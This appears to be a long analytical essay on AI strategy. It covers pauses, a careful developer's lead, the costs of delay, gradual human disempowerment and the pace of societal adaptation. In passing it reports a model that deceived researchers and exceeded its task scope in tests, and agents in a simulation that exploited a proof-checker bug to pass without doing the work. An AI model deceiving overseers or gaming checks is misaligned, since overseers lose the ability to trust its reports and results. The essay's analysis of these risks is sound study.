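AI may speed up alignment research more than capability research where capability researchers have to wait for huge training runs and alignment researchers don't. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues learned a great deal by replaying an incident with existing models, without the enormous expense of training a new one. Developers can also choose to give alignment a larger share of their AI labour.

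Suppose alignment needs five years of work at today's speed and the deadline arrives after six years of capability research, which leaves a year to spare. If AI speeds up 80% of alignment research tenfold, the formula gives a new total of 1.4 years for alignment. The new deadline depends on how much of capability research gets the same speed-up.

| Share of capability research that AI speeds up | New deadline | Result for alignment |
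|---|---:|---|
| 50% | 3.3 years | 1.9 years to spare |
| 80% | 1.68 years | About three months to spare |
| 90% | 1.14 years | About three months late |

Even in the middle row, integration finishes too late if it waits for alignment. Suppose society also needs a treaty that takes a year to negotiate, and AI can't make governments agree any faster. Before the speed-up, negotiators could wait five years for alignment to finish and still conclude the treaty just in time. After the speed-up, if they wait for alignment, they finish after 2.4 years, about nine months too late. If they start now, they finish in a year and meet the deadline in every row of the table.

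## Buying time with a lead or a pause

If AI can't do the remaining work fast enough, people can still try to solve the problems one after another by postponing the deadline. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls the ability to do this "capability restraint". All developers could pause development at once, or a careful developer could get far enough ahead to pause alone for a while.

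### A halt for everyone

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The first condition is mostly about alignment, and the second is about governance. Even if researchers agreed that they had solved alignment, they would still have to persuade the public before the ban could be lifted. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether the conditions were met.

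In November 2025, staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty for the halt the institute wants. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the size of training runs and banned research towards superintelligence. People could keep using the AI they already had. The researchers admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

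In the earlier example, alignment takes four years and integration five, so doing one after the other misses the six-year deadline by three years. If capability research stops until alignment is finished, the deadline moves back four years to year ten, and the sequence finishes a year early. In the notation of the scheduling conditions, A + I ≤ D becomes A + I ≤ D + A, which simplifies to I ≤ D.

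The sequence now works whenever integration alone would fit before the original deadline, however long alignment takes. A halt would probably slow alignment research, because researchers would not have the newer systems that many of them want to study. Slower research would make the halt longer but would not make it fail.

The calculation assumes that nobody cheats and that the halt lasts as long as alignment takes. If one country continues in secret, the deadline keeps getting closer. Supporters of a pause know this. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter repeatedly explains that China and the United States would pause together and that companies could keep running their existing models, but agrees that China might refuse or defect. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the main criticisms of one detailed plan for an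 international slowdown, and the first two are that America would never do it and that China wouldn't either.

### The dispute over "Against SURA"

Because a global halt may never happen, some people want a fallback that doesn't need everyone's agreement. Alexander defended such a fallback in autumn 2026 in the LessWrong post *Against SURA*, where SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. According to that definition, SURA's supporters believe that companies worried about alignment should stop even if their rivals continue, that worried employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if others race ahead.

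Alexander sorts the alternatives into two groups. Plan A covers efforts to get a global pause, and Plan C covers what people do without one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, later summarised Plan C in four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause.
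3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Alexander would prefer Plan A but thinks it will probably fail. If it does, many of the futures that go well are ones where Plan C worked, so people should be wary of damaging it. Persuading the most careful companies to stop, or their most careful staff to leave, would put less careful people in the lead. Decker (2026) adds in *Three Points About AI Safety* that extra monitoring and delays are expensive, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, the others would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks.

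Mowshowitz replied on 2 November. He agreed that people should prepare for Plan A to fail, and called this Alexander's strongest point, but doubted that SURA harms Plan C as much as Alexander claims. He argued that a few resignations, unlike the departure of every careful researcher, may do little harm to a company while drawing a lot of attention to the danger, which could help both plans. He also argued that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

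A day later the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objected in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In the better version he describes, a leading company announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves the affected staff to alignment and to improving products, so they remain available. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

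This version answers much of Alexander's objection, since a company whose rivals don't respond loses only the time it spent on the trial. That loss could still be serious, because a company with a three-month lead that waited two months for a response would have one month left.

Irving also disputes that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do than to get them to pause outright. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and companies rarely act on such evidence. This is a good point, but the problem partly applies to Irving's plan too. The company that pauses first must eventually judge whether the others have followed, and its competitors will have reasons to appear to be about to pause.

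On 28 November, Buterin (2026) objected to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Alexander's own earlier essays had urged people to act in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. Buterin argues that Plan C fails this test because it amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls to win the AI race. In both cases, people who believe they are the good side speed up to gain power before the bad side does.

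The objection also matters in practice, because almost any developer can believe that it is the careful one. If two rivals both adopt Plan C, each works harder to widen its lead, neither gains on the other, and both reach the dangerous level sooner, with less alignment research done.

Alexander answered that he had always put a mutual pause first and a pause among the careful companies second. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the part of his reply explaining why the better side doesn't have to give up if no agreement is reached. Alexander wrote that countries should do everything they can to avoid war, but that he would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons together, but wouldn't want one to disarm while its enemies kept theirs.

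Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the danger that the careful side creates. In one of Pace's alternative comparisons, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would have to stop the militia too. Unlike Ukraine's weapons, which don't threaten to destroy Ukraine, a careful company's superintelligence might kill everyone, including its makers.

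Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to how much safer the careful company would be, and how likely its withdrawal is to change what others do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposes that things have an 80% chance of going right if the careful company moves fast, and 60% if somebody else does. Suppose also that the careful company has an even chance of getting there first, and that a global pause would raise the odds of a good outcome to 95%. Then:

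- if the company continues, the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%
- if it stops and nobody follows, the chance is 60%
- if stopping has a probability x of bringing about a global pause, the chance is 60% + 35x percentage points

Stopping is better if x, the chance that one company's pause triggers a global one, is above about 29%. If the company were certain to finish first by continuing, x would have to exceed 57%. The threshold falls if the company's presence makes everyone else race harder, as Mowshowitz and Buterin fear, because then continuing also lowers the 80% and the 60%. Few people would put x as high as 29%, but the threshold would be much lower for someone who thought the careful company's AI was nearly as dangerous as its rivals'.

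### Whether the leads are long enough

For Plan C to work, the lead when the pause begins has to be at least as long as the serial time that alignment still needs. The relevant lead is over the nearest developer that doesn't join the pause, so a single uncooperative American company could matter more than all the Chinese ones.

Open-weight models give the clearest public evidence of the size of a lead, because anyone can download and test them. They also limit any pause, since their developers can't withdraw them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a public proprietary model first reached the score of the current best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and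 it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates an average of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap in hacking skill, which may matter more for safety. The best available figures for the gaps between companies come from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes.

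| Comparison | Lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best public model over best open-weight model, general tests | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best public model over best US open-weight model, general tests | 177 days | Raschka |
| Closed over open-weight models, length of task completed | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Closed over open-weight models, hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
| One leading US company over another | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym |
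| US companies over Chinese models | Rarely more than 6–12 months | Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym |

The true leads could be longer, because the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. They could also be shorter, because each figure is the time the leader took to make the progress that separates the two models, and a rival moving twice as fast would need half as long. If someone stole the leader's model, the lead would disappear, and a long pause would give thieves more time to try.

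The lead in Plan C could therefore be expected to last about a year at most, and three months is quite possible. Suppose alignment still needs two or five years of work at today's speed, and AI can make some share of that work ten times faster. The same formula as before shows how large that share must be for alignment to be finished within the lead.

| Lead | Two years of alignment work left | Five years left |
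|---|---:|---:|
| 12 months | 56% | 89% |
| 6 months | 83% | 100% |
| 3 months | 97% | Not possible |

If alignment needs five more years of work, speeding up every part of that work tenfold would still leave six months of it, which is three months too long for a three-month lead. Pausing to finish alignment looks much better if researchers are nearly done before the pause begins.

Plan C has one advantage over an ordinary race. A company that has paused can put its strongest AI to work on alignment, while its rivals have to advance capability with weaker AI. Alignment may then gain more from AI labour than capability does, at least until the rivals catch up. But the leader would be relying on an AI it didn't yet know how to make safe, which was why it had paused.

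In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that a lead could ever be enough, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and governments then to negotiate. If talks fail and China is determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. This puts Plan A first and keeps whatever lead remains as a fallback, though the initial pause would use up some of it.

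Integration does even worse than alignment under Plan C, because the careful companies release their AI at the last possible moment, when they have used up their lead. Suppose they are 12 months ahead and alignment takes ten, which leaves society two months to prepare before a less careful rival reaches the same level. If society needs a treaty that takes a year to negotiate, and negotiators wait for alignment, they finish ten months too late. To finish in time, they would have to start no later than the day the pause begins.

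Supporters of using a lead to win time for alignment could reply that an aligned superintelligence would protect society from the less careful systems that followed. Perhaps it would, but the company that owned it would then be defending the world, and everyone else would have little time to decide on what terms. Whichever company won the race would be left to decide who holds power.

### What companies have delayed so far

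Companies have shown some willingness to give up time for safety. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026: *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks (Gangwar, 2026: *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*).

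OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited at most about two months longer than planned for a new top model, and possibly only a few days. That was a real commercial sacrifice in a close race, but OpenAI's research may not have slowed by the same amount, because a company can train its next model while withholding the current one from customers.

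On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect it better from theft. One of StanislavKrym's commenters wondered whether Anthropic would spend those weeks on a later stage of training that it had planned anyway, which outsiders cannot easily check.

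Even a genuine six-week delay may postpone the deadline by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research and everyone else's continue in the meantime. Lifland's model gives a median postponement of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

Amodei also proposed that developers should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build later ones. Lifland estimates that a rule like this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait. Such a rule delays the deadline by more than the training pause does because it slows the feedback from each model to the next. The delay is still a matter of months, while the earlier estimates of the time needed for alignment and integration run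 to years.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic tries to set an example that others copy, and denies that its strategy is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He accepts that Anthropic can set an example more effectively when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds that this concedes too much, because if Anthropic can set an example from second place, as Amodei says it can to some extent, it could do so without speeding up the race as much.

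### What delay costs

Delay also harms people who might die while they wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to calculate this harm in the 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die without a very large advance in medicine.

The simplest version of the model assumes that people have about 40 years left on average, and that an aligned superintelligence would end ageing and most disease, raising that to about 1,400 years. Going ahead then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence only doubled the 40 years people have left, the threshold would be 50%.

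That version offers a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. The fuller models let people wait while safety research lowers the risk. For example, suppose that 1% of people die each year and that a year of research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. If the risk starts at 20%, waiting a year reduces it to 18%, and the average person's chance of living to enjoy the benefits rises from 80% to 0.99 × 82% ≈ 81.2%. If the risk starts at 5%, waiting a year reduces it to 4.5%, but that chance falls from 95% to 0.99 × 95.5% ≈ 94.5%. Waiting is worthwhile while the risk is high and falling quickly, but not once safety research runs into diminishing returns.

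Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once people have the real system to study. He therefore finds that, under many assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly until superintelligence is within reach, then pause briefly before using it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It resembles Plan C, but Bostrom calculates when people should launch, and they may not have the lead they would need to wait. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

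The main criticism of the model is that it counts only people alive now. Bostrom chose this assumption deliberately, but it largely determines the answer. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On that view, even a tiny gain in safety would justify a pause of years. Someone who gives future people some weight, but less than equal weight, could easily favour a delay of decades.

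The other worry about delay is that it might never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on enormous investment, which depends on momentum. If a pause broke that momentum, investors might not return, and AI would advance only as fast as computer chips improved. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

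Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, finds this fear hard to understand. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to the fear of a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it.

Grace is probably right that a permanent stop is unlikely, since people would still know how to build these systems and would still want the benefits. wolajacy's argument is more convincing as a warning that a short pause could turn into a long one. Even a long pause might be acceptable. If 1% of people die each year, about a tenth of those alive today would die during a ten-year pause, before seeing the benefits. If the pause cut the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 5%, the average person's chance of seeing the benefits would still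 rise from 75% to about 86%. If it only cut the risk from 15% to 10%, that chance would fall from 85% to about 81%, and the pause would be a bad choice for anyone who cared only about people now alive.

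## How each problem changes the others

A lead or a pause can give people time to solve one problem before they start the next, but this only helps if the first problem stays solved. In the earlier example, researchers solve alignment after four years and society then spends five years adapting. This assumes that the researchers' solution still works in year nine, after powerful AI has changed companies, governments and its users.

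Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* divides the future into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they have to keep control of the future even though AI outperforms them at nearly everything. One commenter worried that readers would think Phase 2 starts only after Phase 1 ends, when parts of Phase 2 are already making Phase 1 harder. The commenter's main example was national rivalry. Some people feel a patriotic need for their country to build AGI first, and those close to the work may be deceiving themselves about how much control they have, or even about who the AI will be aligned with.

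### How society changes the alignment problem

Competition affects which alignment methods a developer is willing to use. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and a new method makes its models safer but slows its progress by 20%. The rival gains about six days every month and catches up after 15 months. If the method halves the company's speed, the rival catches up after six months. Researchers could therefore find a solution that works but no company in a close race is willing to use.

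Developers already describe this pressure, as Amodei did when he objected to a pause, but it is much less clear how much alignment work the pressure prevents.

Releasing a model can also let others undo its alignment. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining a public model and made it far more helpful for creating pandemic viruses. Even if the original developer aligned such a model well, someone who downloads it can remove the alignment.

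Even a model that nobody tampers with may become less aligned, because the values of the people it serves can change. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system influences the values that people later use to judge it. For example, years of talking to AI might make people more willing to let it act on its own. They might then approve of an AI that makes many decisions for them, even though they would once have objected to it.

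Much simpler systems can already distort the data they learn from. Großmann cites work by Ensign and colleagues (2018) on software that sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime. Officers record more crime wherever they go, so the software can send more and more of them to the same places.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar effect in ordinary use of AI. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find ones that could give users false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

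Users gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe cases more often than to conversations in general. This matters for alignment because developers train models partly on what people prefer, often using a preference model that predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it still sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to disempower the user. People who come to rely on AI could therefore approve of answers that deepen their reliance, and so teach the next model to give more of them.

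The study measured the approval but didn't show that it made later models worse. Worrying conversations did become more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell why, and it may be that different people started sending feedback.

Großmann argues more broadly that success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. People could agree on what an AI should do and still fail to build one that reliably does it. Even if they built one, many copies of it might behave badly as a group. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which teams of AI agents were better than single agents at reaching business goals but scored worse on ethics. All the agents ran on models that Anthropic had trained to follow the same written principles.

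Saying that success isn't guaranteed is a much weaker claim than predicting failure, and Großmann concedes several points. People who disagree about values might still agree on a fair process for choosing an AI's principles, though someone has to define what is fair. Researchers might prove that a system is safe, though the proof would be only as good as its description of the world. Many uses also don't need perfect alignment. Großmann replies that rare failures add up, because a system that fails once in a million tasks will fail about 100 times a day if people give it 100 million tasks a day.

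Großmann also admits that none of the group experiments established that each agent was perfectly aligned at the start. The experiments do show that good behaviour can weaken when agents work together, so a developer that has tested one agent still has to test the group. Großmann concludes that waiting for a solution to alignment, which may never come, could delay protections that society already needs.

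### How people could lose influence to obedient AI

Even if alignment stays solved and every AI system does what its owner wants, someone could use AI to seize power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns of this risk from people with a near-monopoly on aligned AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose their influence slowly, without a coup or any rebellion by AI.

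Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy or going on strike, and partly because institutions need people. About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so companies depend on people both to do the work and to buy the results. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need may do more than elections to keep governments serving people, and that we overlook it because it has always been there.

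AI could remove the need in steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more and more jobs. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival countries.
2. Less of the economy's income goes to wages. Strikes lose their force, and most people have less money with which to influence what companies make.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and use AI for policing and administration. They have less reason to keep citizens educated or content, and can stop protests more easily.
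4. AI companies use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them to replace still more people.

Some obvious remedies only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend heavily on the government just as it is coming to need them less.

The closest historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue. They need less tax from their citizens and can often ignore them more easily. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place first. Norway still needed its people as workers and soldiers, though, so we can't infer from it what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

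*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the AI. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they produce goes to their human owners, who can have AI invest it. A small group would then likely hold most of the power. The post guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as either this concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For people outside the small group, the difference between everyone losing power and that group keeping it may not matter much.

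One commenter on the post replied that ownership on paper can mean very little. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has hardly any say in how the government spends it. Another commenter replied that the way British kings lost their power looks more like a violent takeover than gradual disempowerment, because Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and a later revolt overthrew James II.

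The post also argues that the few people who run the leading companies and governments are unlikely to compete until they lose control, because truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger and help them cooperate. This is a serious objection, but the leaders would still have to agree on how to divide the gains, which could be as hard as it would be for two countries racing to superintelligence.

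Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, instead criticises the scenario for including plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that corrects them, as if people would watch themselves lose power without organising against it. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, because people act on what they expect to happen. A healthy bank can fail if its customers believe it is about to, and a belief that superintelligence is near could similarly cause turmoil whether or not it is true. A backlash might prevent disempowerment, but it might also ruin a careful plan to solve the problems in sequence, because governments would have to respond to the public before researchers had finished work on alignment.

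Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's post about the paper, asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, and most people don't regret that. But their power passed to other people, and their families could still earn a living by working. Neither would be true for humanity if AI did all the work and made the important decisions.

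The argument that AI could gradually disempower people still relies on theory and historical comparison, because no society has ever been able to do without human labour. If the argument is right, people would need to protect their influence while institutions still depend on them. They would have to do much of this before alignment is solved, since aligned AI is what companies and governments would want to use in place of people.

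### How alignment changes the pace of capability

Nielsen argues that much alignment work speeds up capability development, because AI that behaves well is easier to sell. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which supporters of putting capability first cite as a success for alignment research. Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s, and it later made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots. ChatGPT became one of the fastest-adopted products in history, and its success helped draw enormous sums of money into a race towards superintelligence.

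ChatGPT's success is easier to document than how much this one technique sped up AI progress. Other companies were already building large models, and one of them might have found another way to make a chatbot pleasant to use.

Even a modest effect could upset a sequential plan. Suppose the deadline is nine years away, just enough time for four years of alignment followed by five years of integration. At the end of year four, researchers solve alignment, AI becomes more profitable, and new investment makes capability research 25% faster. The remaining five years of capability research now take four, so the deadline moves to the end of year eight and integration finishes a year late. The parallel plan, which takes seven years, still finishes in time.

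Nielsen concludes that alignment is only one part of making AI safe, not that people should leave AI unaligned. A swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics may need stronger arms, but one who only does arm exercises will eventually get slower. Similarly, a powerful AI's safety depends partly on the world around it, including how well people can defend themselves against the dangerous technologies it helps to invent. Companies pay for alignment research because it improves their products, so Nielsen thinks one more person will usually do more good by working on governance or defence.

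The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes replied that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, its alignment is what matters. Nielsen answered that plenty of people would still work on alignment, and that alignment work has probably brought superintelligence closer while making it less likely that there will be only one.

Nielsen's argument applies better to some alignment work than to the rest. Training that makes a model polite produces a better product, while a test that reveals deception can keep a product off the market, as happened when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

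That decision also shows how poor alignment can slow AI down. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists two main obstacles to superintelligence that are closely connected to alignment, though it doesn't list alignment itself. One is the difficulty of evaluating AI that is better than people. If a system learns to get high scores without doing the work, researchers can no longer tell from the scores whether it is improving, and progress may stall.

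In a simulated mathematics conference, AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a difficult problem for a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, and their answers passed the check without solving the original problems. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. The experimenters thought these agents could have contained the cheating if they'd had a way to get someone to intervene.

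The other obstacle is a deliberate slowdown after an accident or a public backlash. Genewein and colleagues warn that economic and military competition could override such a slowdown, and they leave open how much either obstacle will matter. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic so far have been short.

Poor alignment slows capability development only when someone notices it. Customers and investors respond to how well a model appears to behave, so a model with hidden faults could speed up competition as much as one with none. A plan that counts on visible failures to slow development would therefore be least reliable for the most dangerous systems.

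### Solving connected problems in turn

Engineers often solve connected problems one after another. For example, air pressure bends an aircraft wing, and the bend changes the pressure. Engineers can calculate the pressure for one shape, work out how far the wing bends, and recalculate the pressure for the new shape. If each correction is much smaller than the last, they need only a few rounds.

The same idea gives a rough test for the sequential approach. Let A and I again be the years that alignment and integration take, and suppose that each time people finish both, the changes they have made reopen a share r of the work. The second round takes r(A + I) years, the third takes r²(A + I), and so on. If r is less than 1, the rounds add up to:

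(A + I) / (1 − r)

If alignment takes four years and integration takes five, solving them in sequence takes nine years when nothing has to be redone. It takes ten years if each round of work reopens 10% of the previous round's work, and 18 if it reopens half. If each round reopens all of it, people never finish. Working on both problems at once wouldn't prevent conflicts between their solutions, but people would discover many of them earlier.

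The formula assumes that people can always correct their first answer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they could, because a gradual problem would give them time to study it as it developed and to respond with the help of powerful AI. A huge number of AI researchers could also keep improving alignment, so a fairly good first solution might get better with time. Mowshowitz accepts that asking an aligned AI what to do next could work, but warns against making this the main plan, because before asking, people may take steps they can't reverse, such as making AGI available to everyone.

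The table sets out how good the evidence is for each interaction and what it implies for the order of work.

| Interaction | Evidence | Implication for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Competition limits spending on alignment | Developers describe it, but its size is unclear | Start reducing rivalry before alignment is finished |
| People remove the alignment of public models | Shown by experiment | Decide who should have a model before publishing it |
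| AI changes the values that people judge it by | Users' approval measured by Sharma and colleagues; lasting change argued from theory | Return to alignment after release |
| Institutions stop needing people | Theory and historical comparison | Protect people's influence before AI replaces their work |
| Better alignment speeds up capability | One strong example, ChatGPT | Expect an earlier deadline if alignment goes well |
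| Poor alignment slows capability | A few short delays | Don't rely on it for extra time |

Developers can usually correct a model they still control, so drifting values are a reason to return to alignment later rather than abandon the sequence. Gradual disempowerment is much harder to leave until later, because people who had lost their influence over companies and governments would also have lost their main means of regaining it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, which could reveal the problem while voters and workers still have some power. In response, Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do about the problem once it was detected.

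## How long society takes to adapt

The examples so far mostly use five years for integration, a number chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic. No single number would be right, because people start using AI much faster than organisations change their work, governments bring laws into force or engineers repair vulnerable systems. A plan that leaves integration until last has to allow enough time for whichever of these changes must happen before the deadline, and some take a decade or more.

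### How fast people start using AI

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all, about one in seven people alive. Most of them could try it on a device they already owned, without paying or asking permission.

These figures count someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who works with AI all day. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, cites a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A year later, the economists who ran the survey, Bick, Blandin and Deming, estimated that the share had risen to 5.7%.

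Narayanan and Kapoor even doubt that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Generative AI reached 40% of US adults within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas the computer took three years to reach 20%. But computers were expensive, and the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people spent using each technology.

### How fast organisations change their work

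Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electrification hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little when they put electric power into factories laid out for an older technology. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to experiment.

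National figures for 2026 suggest that AI is still at an early stage of this process. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his evidence that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. But national averages can hide losses in particular occupations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted substantial job losses among copywriters and translators in 2025.

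Some organisations are changing much faster than factories did. At Google DeepMind, for instance, heavy use of AI in coding roughly doubled within months. Software companies are probably among the fastest to adapt, because their staff understand the technology and can usually undo a mistake.

Organisations have to introduce AI more slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because companies could let them drive in harder conditions only after they had proved safe in easier ones. More engineers might have shortened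 this, but companies would still have had to go through each stage.

### How fast laws take effect

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act, the best-documented case of a large AI law, in April 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the law will take full effect in August 2028, more than seven years after it was proposed.

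| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law |
| July 2024 | EU publishes the final text |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI apply |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply and enforcement starts |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply (originally August 2027) |

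The EU's AI Act was proposed more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. Such rework is a drawback of governing early. But lawmakers already had a draft to amend, and the new rules applied less than three years after ChatGPT's release. A law started from scratch in late 2022 would probably have taken longer.

The EU gave delays in writing technical standards as one reason for the postponements. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following official standards, and the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write those for high-risk AI. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU finished changing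 the law on 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

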